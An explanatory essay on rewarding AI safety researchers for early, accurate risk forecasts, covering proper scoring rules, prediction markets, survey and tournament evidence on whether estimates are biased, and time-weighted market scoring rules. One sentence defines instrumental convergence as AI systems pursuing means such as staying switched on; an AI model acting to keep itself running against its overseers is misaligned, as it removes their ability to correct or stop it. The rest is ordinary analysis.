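# Paying AI safety researchers for early and accurate risk forecasts

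## What does it mean to pay for an unbiased risk estimate?

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm, through accident or misuse, and how to prevent it. Companies, governments and funders ask them for risk estimates, which are probabilities that a specified harmful event will happen by a specified date. Many of these researchers work for the companies whose systems they assess or depend on grants, and nearly all of them would prefer the risks to be low. This gives some reason to suspect that their estimates are too low. One proposed remedy is to pay them for accurate forecasts, and to pay more for forecasts that come early enough to act on. The money could come through a prediction market or directly from a sponsor who wants to use the forecasts.

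### A release decision

Suppose a company must decide whether to release a newly trained model. It asks its safety researchers how likely a serious incident is within a year, and one of them answers 5%. For that number to be useful, the company and the researcher must agree on what it refers to. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck lists what such a question must specify. He mostly has forecasts by AI models in mind, but the list applies equally well to people. In his example, OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 before June 1, 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The forecaster gives the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people, anywhere in the world, by June 1, 2029, with access to the model as a substantial contributing cause. If OpenAI never deploys the model,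 the question lapses and nobody learns whether the forecast was accurate.

Release decisions already rely on staff judgment, though less formally. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic's simple way of ruling this out was to check that the model scored below set benchmark thresholds, but the model had roughly reached them. According to the system card published with the model, the decision therefore rested mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of employees, in which none of the 16 participants believed the model could do the job with current or near-future tooling.

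METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later examined an Anthropic risk report that relied on the same survey. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several ways the answers could have been skewed toward low risk. The lowest possible answer to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. The label above that question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up with them to clarify what they meant. Afterwards, fifteen of the sixteen employees' answers were under 50%, and the remaining employee had never directly answered.

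METR found no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it had only summaries of them. It also agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The case therefore doesn't prove that the employees were biased, but it illustrates how a survey can be biased even if nobody lies.

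### How bias becomes visible

A single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If the company releases its model and a serious incident follows, the researcher who said 5% was not necessarily wrong, since things with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. A year without an incident would also be little evidence that the researcher was right, because a colleague who said 15% thought an incident unlikely too.

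You can detect bias by comparing a researcher's forecasts with each question's resolution (the official decision on whether the event happened). Of all the events to which the researcher gave a 5% chance, about 5% should happen if the forecasts are well calibrated. If 15% happen, the forecasts were too low.

Detecting an underestimate takes many questions. If a researcher says 5% on each of twenty questions when the true chance is 15%, about three incidents should occur. But even if 5% were correct for every question, three or more incidents would occur about one time in thirteen. With 30 incidents in 200 questions, luck is no longer a serious explanation. These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI risk often aren't, because one stolen model or new attack technique could settle a dozen of them at once.

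Because disasters are rare, Abaluck proposes that forecasters also predict more frequent "validation events", such as model release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and security incidents short of catastrophe. These provide a usable sample fairly quickly. However, someone who is well calibrated about release dates may not be well calibrated about biological attacks, and testing them on more release dates won't show whether they are.

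In a release decision, optimism is a systematic tendency to give harmful outcomes lower probabilities, or good outcomes higher ones, than the evidence or later frequencies support. Overconfidence is a tendency to give probabilities that are too extreme in either direction, such as 10% for things that happen 20% of the time and 90% for things that happen 80% of the time. The two look the same in forecasts of rare harms because both make the estimates too low. Forecasts of unlikely good outcomes help distinguish them. If asked how likely a long-shot safety technique is to work by next year, an overconfident researcher will tend to answer too low, while an optimistic one will answer too high. A sponsor who asks only about rare disasters could therefore pay to correct optimism when the actual problem is overconfidence.

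Risk estimates also contain noise, which is random variation between people or over time. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a plan for forecasting tournaments on threats to human survival, distinguishes this noise from bias. Averaging the estimates of twenty researchers removes much of the noise, but not a bias they all share.

### Sincere bias and reporting bias

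A researcher's risk estimate can be too low for two reasons. Suppose the evidence, weighed fairly, supports 15%. One researcher weighs it badly, perhaps out of hope or long familiarity with the system, and tells the company 5%, honestly believing it. This is sincere bias, an error in the belief itself. Another researcher believes 15% but also tells the company 5%, because a launch date is near or because nobody else in the room has said anything above 10%. This is reporting bias, a gap between what a person believes and says.

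METR's complaints about the Anthropic survey concern both the candor and the accuracy of the answers. The selective follow-ups could have changed what employees were willing to say. METR also doubted that employees could judge the model accurately, citing its experience with randomized trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity. Employees might therefore have misjudged the model even if they answered frankly.

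If payment depends on what happens, a researcher who believes the risk is 15% but reports 5% expects to lose money by doing so, and has a reason to report 15% instead. A researcher who actually believes 5% has no such reason to change the estimate. Payment could still help by making it worthwhile to examine the evidence more closely, but that depends on how people think, and no formula guarantees it.

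Forecasters can also overstate risk. Karger and colleagues describe a dispute among people who forecast existential risks, some of whom think that underestimating such a risk is much worse than overestimating it and that scoring should reflect this. They expect the forecasters who think disaster is imminent to be the most willing to overstate the risk and to insist that they believe the overstated number. Karger and colleagues think forecasters should report unbiased estimates, and policymakers should account for the greater harm of a missed disaster when deciding how to respond. For example, a company can refuse to release a model because of a 5% risk, but it should not ask its researchers to report that risk as 20%.

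### Payments that reward honesty

A payment rule that seems natural can easily reward researchers for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a researcher receives $10,000 multiplied by the probability they gave to whatever happened. A report of 15% then earns $1,500 if there is an incident and $8,500 if there isn't. A researcher who believes the risk is 15% and reports it can expect 0.15 × $1,500 + 0.85 × $8,500, or $7,450, but could expect $8,500 by reporting 0%. For rare harms, this rule would produce overly optimistic forecasts, because everyone who believes the risk is under 50% would do best to report zero. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses a rule of this kind to show how a payment can give an expert an incentive to lie.

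A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster who cares only about the expected payment does best by reporting what he or she believes. The best known is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score, which rests on the squared error of the probability. Write *p* for the reported probability and *b* for the researcher's belief. Let the outcome be 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it does not, and let the sponsor pay

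K(1 − (outcome − p)²).

The researcher thinks the incident has probability *b*, in which case the squared error is (1 − p)², and otherwise the squared error is p². The expected squared error is therefore

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b − 2bp + p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)².

The first term, b(1 − b), depends only on the researcher's belief, so the choice of report cannot change it. The second term is zero when p = b and positive otherwise. The researcher therefore maximizes expected pay by reporting b, and any other report lowers it by K(p − b)².

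Take K = $10,000 and the researcher who believes 15% but is tempted to say 5%.

| Report | Payment if no incident | Payment if incident | Expected payment at a belief of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $9,775 | $2,775 | $8,725 |
| 5% | $9,975 | $975 | $8,625 |

If a researcher believes the risk is 15%, reporting 5% instead earns them $200 more if the event doesn't happen and $1,800 less if it does. On average they lose $100, which is $10,000 × (0.05 − 0.15)².

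Reporting 5% instead of 15% costs the researcher only $100. Smaller distortions cost far less because the loss depends on the square of the gap, so reporting 12% instead of 15% costs $9. A researcher who thinks a low number will please a manager might accept a $100 loss, and anything else the researcher could gain or lose from the forecast competes with the payment in the same way. The sponsor would have to set K at $1 million to raise the $100 loss to $10,000. A flat fee for each forecast is worse still. It meets only the standard Neyman calls weakly proper, because the forecaster earns the same amount whether lying or telling the truth.

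The proof guarantees only that researchers do best to report their belief, *b*, however optimistic it is. A researcher who sincerely believes the risk is 5% does best to report 5%, but if the evidence supports 15%, that researcher unknowingly loses the same $100 in expectation. Neyman points out that the expected loss from misreporting is also the value, to the forecaster, of information that would move the belief from the worse estimate to the better one. A proper score therefore penalizes sincere optimism, but it gives researchers a reason to spend an afternoon checking their estimate only if they suspect it is wrong.

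The other widely used rule is the log score, which pays according to the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it differs from the quadratic score in how it treats very low probabilities, and many of the worst AI risks may have very low probabilities. Suppose a researcher believes a risk is 1% but reports 0.1%. Under the quadratic score with K = $10,000, this lowers her expected pay by 81 cents. Under a log score scaled so that moving from 15% to 5% again costs $100, it lowers her expected pay by about $20. A company's decision to release a model could depend on whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 0.1%, and a loss of 81 cents gives the researcher almost no incentive to report the figure she believes.

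Karger and colleagues recommend log-based scores for existential risks for this reason. However, a forecaster who reports 0% for something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. The quadratic score has a finite worst case that a good record can outweigh. No sponsor can collect an infinite fine, so anyone who pays real money based on a log score has to limit how close to zero a report may go. That limit needs some thought because it is also the lowest risk that a forecaster can report.

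### Prediction markets and the proposal

A prediction market gets at the same beliefs through trade. Someone issues a contract that pays $1 if a serious incident happens within the year and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 5 cents, a researcher who believes the chance is 15% can buy it and expect to make 10 cents on each. Such purchases push the price up, and people who think the price too high sell and push it down. Observers then read the price as a probability, which combines the views of everyone who traded and gives more weight to those who risked more. A scoring rule needs only a sponsor and one forecaster, whereas an ordinary market needs people willing to take the other side. On an obscure question there may be nobody. (Market scoring rules, which combine the two devices, get around this.)

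The full proposal pays for early forecasts as well as accurate ones. The quadratic and log scores don't reward speed when they are applied to a person's final forecast. A researcher could wait until after the release, see the first reports of trouble, and then score well by forecasting a 95% risk. But the company needed that forecast while it could still hold the model back. So the payment has to favor the person who moved toward the right answer first.

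Interest in having alignment researchers bet on their own field goes back at least to October 2022. Alignment research is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) complained that prediction markets on AI were almost exclusively about when various capabilities would arrive. He wanted questions that would change what a researcher does next, such as which recent papers on the inner workings of neural networks would look correct and valuable a year or two later.

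The first person to reply went further, calling it insane that there were no liquid, real-money markets on alignment when so many superforecasters (people selected for unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments) moved in the same circles. The commenter argued that expert forecasters should make a living on such markets, with subsidies if necessary, and that alignment researchers "should routinely bet thousands on relevant questions". Another reader objected that US law barred real-money markets on nearly everything except finance and perhaps elections. That objection has since weakened. By 2026, Abaluck could cite contracts on the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi as the standard of precision. Abaluck also suggests that AI companies run internal markets and give employees seed money they must trade with.

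Wentworth thought the bottleneck was a lack of relevant questions, and that the quality of the answers might become the limit later. Writing such questions is hard, as one attempt shows. A reader with the username tailcalled opened markets on four research programs on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. One market was on whether Wentworth's program, Natural Abstractions, would produce an important result by October 20, 2026. The price at one point implied a 27% chance. But tailcalled was to decide the outcome, probably after asking respected researchers such as Wentworth. Traders were therefore forecasting one person's future opinion, which Wentworth might influence even though his own work was being judged. A sponsor could hardly use that price to check whether researchers were too hopeful.

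Wentworth and the readers who replied proposed betting to guide research better, not to correct optimism. Payments for early accuracy can correct optimism only if safety researchers' estimates are optimistic to begin with, and if payment makes both their beliefs and their reports less so. The scheme must also work when forecasters leave their forecasts unchanged long after the evidence has changed, or learn to collect the reward without supplying the information. No one appears to have published a test of such payments on AI safety researchers, so most of the evidence on these points comes from company employees, scientists in other fields and laboratory volunteers.

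## Are AI safety researchers' estimates too optimistic?

Safety researchers at AI companies have reasons to want the risks to be low. They may own shares in their employer or have spent years on a method the company relies on to keep its models safe, and most presumably want to keep their jobs. These incentives could bias even honest researchers. Critics have long suspected that the people who run clinical trials overestimate how well treatments work and underestimate how hard the trials will be to carry out, according to *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022). A safety researcher who predicts whether their own technique will succeed is in much the same position.

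Owning shares in an AI company could raise employees' forecasts of AI's capabilities and lower their forecasts of harm. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid noted in *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* that the value of AI companies depends largely on expectations about what AI will be able to do. An employee with shares therefore gains if people expect the models to be both powerful and harmless.

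Other people expect safety researchers to err toward pessimism. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that many people go into AI because they believe it can change the world, and that anyone who thinks it so powerful will reasonably take disaster seriously. They also think a high "p(doom)" (a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe) has become a way to show commitment to the cause in the safety community, which they call a bit insular. Funding could also bias estimates toward pessimism, because a funder worried about catastrophe has little reason to support a group that concludes the risk is negligible.

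Selection can bias a group's estimates even if nobody in it distorts their own. Suppose a thousand people study the same evidence and their estimates of the risk scatter around 5%. If only those with estimates above 10% find the problem pressing enough to move into AI safety, everyone in the field will have an estimate above 10%. Within an AI company, selection may instead lower estimates, since the employees most alarmed by its models are probably the most likely to leave.

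So we can't infer the direction of the bias from incentives alone, and individuals often defy them. In September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment, had just joined the company's board and safety committee. He nevertheless wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if people build it without more robust alignment.

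### What people have estimated

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The exact wording had a limited effect, since all three versions of the question produced a median of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

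Most of those respondents were not safety researchers, who tend to give higher risk estimates. An older survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, covered technical safety and strategy researchers, including people at OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their median answers to its two questions were 20% and 30%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry experts 3.57. But safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, about ten people at most, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

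The Forecasting Research Institute has put more effort into its questions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters in 2022, who spent months forecasting and trying to change each other's minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a panel that the institute launched in June 2025 and surveys repeatedly. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Its estimates depend heavily on how fast AI progresses by 2030.

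| Group | Date | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts on the panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
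| AI experts on the panel | May–June 2026 | The same catastrophe, if progress is rapid | 10% |

This table can't be read as a trend because the 2026 question includes disasters that fall far short of extinction, and its 10% figure applies only if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

The medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

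*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison of people inside and outside an AI company, found that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The surveys took place in August 2026 and covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The two groups disagree about how quickly AI will improve but largely agree about what it can do today. TecnoAndroid reports that about a quarter of each think current systems can design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would.

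Anthropic employees have high expectations of AI, but they seem more pessimistic than other US workers about its effect on jobs. Most of the employees expect US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expect about 8% or less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 内部调查*.

### Why disagreement doesn't reveal the bias

If one group puts a risk at 10% and another at 1%, at least one of them is wrong, but the gap doesn't show which, or which group is more optimistic in general. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, superforecasters were both the most worried about a major AI accident and the most hopeful about AI overall. Asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. A few weeks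 earlier, in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

Group averages also depend on who chooses to take part. When researchers asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk a version of the 2023 survey question, the average answer was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes this partly to self-selection, since people who already fear AI are more likely to attend such an event.

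Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21% of the whole sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field takes the pattern as a sign that unfamiliarity leads people to dismiss the risk. But people who are already worried could equally be more likely to read the literature, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

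Agreement among estimates is no better a guide to their accuracy. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates varied far less than humans' estimates do. But the models learned from much of the same human writing, so their answers are far from 241 independent judgments.

Discussion did not settle the matter either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. At least one group must be badly wrong, and only outcomes could show which.

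### Forecasts that have resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the tournament's shorter-term questions that had resolved, 38 of 172. The domain experts and the superforecasters had both clearly underestimated AI. The experts had given the results that language models achieved a 21.4% chance on a mathematics test, 25% on a general knowledge test and 43.5% on a reading comprehension test. The superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI systems also performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Over these four questions, the experts' probabilities averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters' averaged 9.7%.

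Faster progress in language models accounts for all four surprises, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The experts may also have done better than the superforecasters on these questions partly because of enthusiasm for the technology. On clean energy, experts again expected more of the technology than superforecasters did, but this time their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

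Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a later survey of 421 people who are more like those this proposal concerns, most with some experience in AI. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. The group predicted AI's scores on tests of ability well. For example, their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual).

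The same people also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. If those probabilities were correct and the questions independent, all three ratings would rise about 12% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too low. Epoch AI attributes the low weapons forecast mainly to forecasters who doubted that models could meaningfully help non-experts.

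More recent forecasts of AI progress have also tended to be low. In April and May 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

The forecasting platform Metaculus reviewed its own record on AI and found that its community's average squared error was 0.207 over 64 resolved yes-or-no questions. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, so the community had some predictive skill, though perhaps not much. But this score measures the size of errors and not their direction, so it can't show whether the forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

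An earlier analysis, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, recoded the questions so that one end of the scale stood for "faster timelines" or "less safe", to check whether forecasters had been too optimistic about safety. But this treats fast progress and danger as the same thing. If AI advances faster than people expected and hurts nobody, they underestimated its capabilities but may well have overestimated the harm.

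OpenAI's higher weapons rating meant that a model could give meaningful help to someone with basic training, not that anyone had built a weapon. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that models will reach this level, a 10% chance of an attack if they do, and no chance of one if they don't. The forecaster's estimate for an attack is then 3%. If models do reach the level, but the true chance of an attack in that case is 1%, the forecaster underestimated the capability and still put the chance of an attack three times too high.

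Still, mistakes about capabilities can make risk estimates too optimistic. The panel's experts think an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. If they are right, anyone who underestimates the speed of progress will also underestimate the risk.

People close to the technology can also overestimate how much it helps them. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced software developers, who worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. The tools made them 19% slower, yet afterwards they still believed they had been about 20% faster. The trial used the tools of early 2025, which are now long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers today. But firsthand experience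 didn't correct the developers' error, and a company that asks its staff how much a model speeds up their research is relying on the same kind of judgment.

### Researchers judging their own work

METR's developers were judging a tool. We have to look to medicine for researchers who forecast the success of their own projects and had those forecasts checked. Benjamin and colleagues wrote to the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered clinical trials, and 740 replied. Before the outcomes were known, each of the 740 gave probabilities that their trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its main measure, recruit as many patients as planned, and finish collecting its main data on time.

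| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit on the main measure | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| Completion on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The investigators' extreme forecasts were mostly high, which shows optimism as well as overconfidence. On recruitment, 158 investigators put their chances at 90% or higher, and only 16 put them at 10% or lower. On timing, the average squared error was 0.52, about twice what they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

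Investigators whose trials succeeded on the main measure had tended to give higher probabilities of success than those whose trials failed. A sponsor could therefore get useful information from such forecasts if it lowered them and had a record of past forecasts and results to show by how much.

Company money doesn't seem to be the main cause of the optimism. Trials with purely commercial sponsors made up 14% of the first group in the table and even less of the other two. Academic investigators have their own reasons to hope for success, and we can't tell from the study whether they believed their forecasts or just thought they were the proper thing to say about their own trials. Nobody paid them for accuracy, and the survey was designed to take no more than five minutes. Only one in six of those invited took part, and more hopeful investigators may have been more likely to respond.

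I expect safety researchers to make similar mistakes on questions such as whether a new technique will hold up when outsiders test it or an evaluation will be ready before the launch.

The parallel with AI risk estimates is limited. Clinical trials have clear endpoints and registered deadlines, and these investigators were forecasting successes rather than rare disasters.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

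Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection. They think that probabilities of extinction from AI, whether high or low, have no sound basis and are guesses presented as measurements. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop.

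Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on other questions can't make such guesses credible. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. They calculate that if the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one gets the better quadratic score.

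The figure of a trillion questions depends on which questions are asked. Most of them concern fairly likely events, on which the two forecasters give identical answers. A sponsor who asks only about rare events can learn much faster. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because a true 1% risk would produce that result only about 5% of the time. This method works for security incidents and equipment failures but not for extinction, where the paper's point still holds.

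Their claim that the log score encourages inflated estimates is less convincing. They argue that an unsure forecaster should report a number from the high end of the plausible range, because reporting zero for an event that then happens carries an unlimited penalty. But suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Reporting the average, 0.505%, gives the best expected log score, because that is the forecaster's overall probability. It is about fifty times the lower figure because the higher one contributes nearly all the risk. Axios reports that inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Such an estimate may be reasonable, but it is weak evidence that anyone is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

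Forecasters reply that almost every event looks unique until someone finds the right comparison. Philip Tetlock, an organizer of the tournament whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, gives the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever done so, but countries had withdrawn from international agreements and abandoned currencies. Participants in the adversarial collaboration had another answer. They looked for questions that will resolve by 2030 and would most change their minds about the long-term risk, so they will at least have some evidence that bears on their disagreement.

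However, the tournament's results partly support the skeptics. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. So we can't use participants' accuracy up to 2025 to decide whether to believe those who say 12% or those who say 0.25%.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts in public policy, but accept that they may help companies and other private decision makers. A company deciding whether to release a model has to judge whether the risk is acceptable anyway, since releasing the model means treating it as acceptable.

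### Where optimism can be shown

The best evidence of optimism comes from medicine and concerns researchers' forecasts about their own projects. Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low, by a wide margin in the 2022 tournament and a smaller one in the 2025 survey. These two kinds of forecast are a natural starting point for a sponsor worried about optimism, because their outcomes are known within a year or two.

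Forecasts of actual harm have very little track record. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 and, if one happens by then, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Together, these imply a roughly 15% chance by 2031. But this is a single event, and a fair test of the experts' accuracy would need many smaller, more frequent ones.

Estimates of extinction risk can't be tested in this way. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives, the result will barely distinguish between them, because someone who put the risk by 2100 at 0.38% gave survival a 99.6% chance, and someone who put it at 20% still gave survival an 80% chance.

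## How can a market pay for forecasts that are both early and accurate?

If a sponsor scores only each researcher's final forecast, researchers have no reason to forecast early. The usual remedy is a market scoring rule, a market that uses a formula to pay each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast. Robin Hanson proposed it in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) to keep the advantages of a scoring rule without requiring the sponsor to combine separate opinions when many people take part.

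### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The sponsor opens with a forecast of its own, and anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. After resolution, whoever made the change receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one. With the log score, the k-th forecaster receives

b[ln p_k(y) − ln p_(k−1)(y)],

where y is what actually happened, p_k(y) is the probability that the k-th forecast gave to it, and b is a sum of money that sets the stakes.

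Suppose a company opens a market on whether a new model will cause a serious incident within a year. It starts the forecast at 5% and sets b at $10,000. Ana, a safety researcher, has a worrying test result and moves the forecast to 15%. Ben has other evidence and moves it to 30%.

| Change | If the incident happens | If it doesn't | Expected payment at the forecaster's own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
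| Ana, 5% to 15% | 1.10b, or $10,990 | −0.11b, or −$1,110 | $700 |
| Ben, 15% to 30% | 0.69b, or $6,930 | −0.19b, or −$1,940 | $720 |
| Company's total payment | 1.79b, or $17,920 | −0.31b, or −$3,050 | |

Ana can make the same trade by buying contracts that each pay $1 if the incident happens. She buys about 12,100 of them, and the price rises from 5 cents to 15 cents as she buys, so she pays $1,110 in total, which she loses if there is no incident.

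The company owes Ana the score of her 15% forecast, but Ben owes the company the same amount for replacing it. All the scores between the opening forecast and the last one cancel in this way, so the company pays b[ln p_last(y) − ln p_0(y)] in total. Hanson (2007) points out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that a thousand forecasters therefore cost no more than one forecaster who ends at the same number.

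This also limits the company's loss. If the market opens at 5%, the company loses the most when the forecast reaches 100% and the incident happens, which costs b × ln 20, or about $30,000. If the market opens at 50%, the most it can lose is b × ln 2, or $6,930. But Hanson shows that a sponsor minimizes its expected payment by opening at its own belief, so a company that believes the risk is 5% doesn't expect to save money by opening at 50%. If it opens at 5%, it should expect to pay at most about $2,000, even if the traders eventually become certain of the outcome.

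The parameter b is in effect the price the company pays for information. A forum post, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, suggests setting b according to the question's importance, and perhaps lowering it once key information is public and therefore free.

Suppose Carla has seen the same test result as Ana and also believes 15%, but she gets to the market an hour later. The forecast already stands at 15%, so her payment is b[ln 0.15 − ln 0.15], which is zero. If Carla had arrived first, she would have expected to make $700. Nobody can earn anything by supplying information that the forecast already reflects.

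This rewards being first, which isn't quite the same as being early. If Ana is the only person with the test result and expects nobody else to find it, she expects the same $700 whether she reports it in January or the night before the release. A company that needs time to act on her forecast has to pay separately for early reporting.

### Averaging a score over time

Forecasting sites mostly reward early forecasts by averaging scores over time. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a typical method, in which the site carries each forecast forward until the forecaster changes it, calculates a quadratic score for each day the forecaster has a forecast in place, and averages the daily scores.

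Suppose a question runs for 100 days and ends with an incident. Ana moves from 15% to 60% on day 50, so her average squared error is 0.44. Ben makes the same change on day 90, and his average is 0.67. Ana does better because she held the more accurate forecast for longer. Forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, since each day's score is proper and today's report affects only the days until the next update.

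However, Good Judgment Open gives no score for days before a person's first forecast. If Carla makes her first forecast on day 90, at 60%, her average error is only 0.16. Basing prizes on these averages would therefore encourage people to start late. One solution is to pay for each day's improvement over a fixed baseline forecast, and nothing for days without a forecast. Researchers who believe their own forecasts then expect to earn more from every extra day.

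Averaging, by contrast, gives forecasters little reward for updating near the end of a question. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016), which announced the site's change to averaging, acknowledged that a last-minute prediction would now have very little effect on the score. An update on day 95 of 100 changes only a twentieth of the average. A company would therefore pay its researchers least for vigilance in the last week before a release, when a new finding might matter most. It could add what Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls a spot score, which counts only the forecast in place at a specified time, such as the morning of the release decision.

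The larger problem is that researchers who can see the group's forecast can copy it every day and score as well as the group does without contributing anything. Metaculus partly prevents this by hiding the group's forecast when a question first opens. A market scoring rule doesn't need this precaution, because it pays nothing for a forecast that repeats the current one.

### Weighting the market payment by time

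A sponsor can keep the market and also reward early forecasts by multiplying each payment by a weight, w(t), that depends on when the forecaster made the change. If the weights fall over the year, an improvement that earns $700 in January might earn only $350 in June. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) analyzes a market of this kind, in which the weight shrinks by a constant factor as trading goes on.

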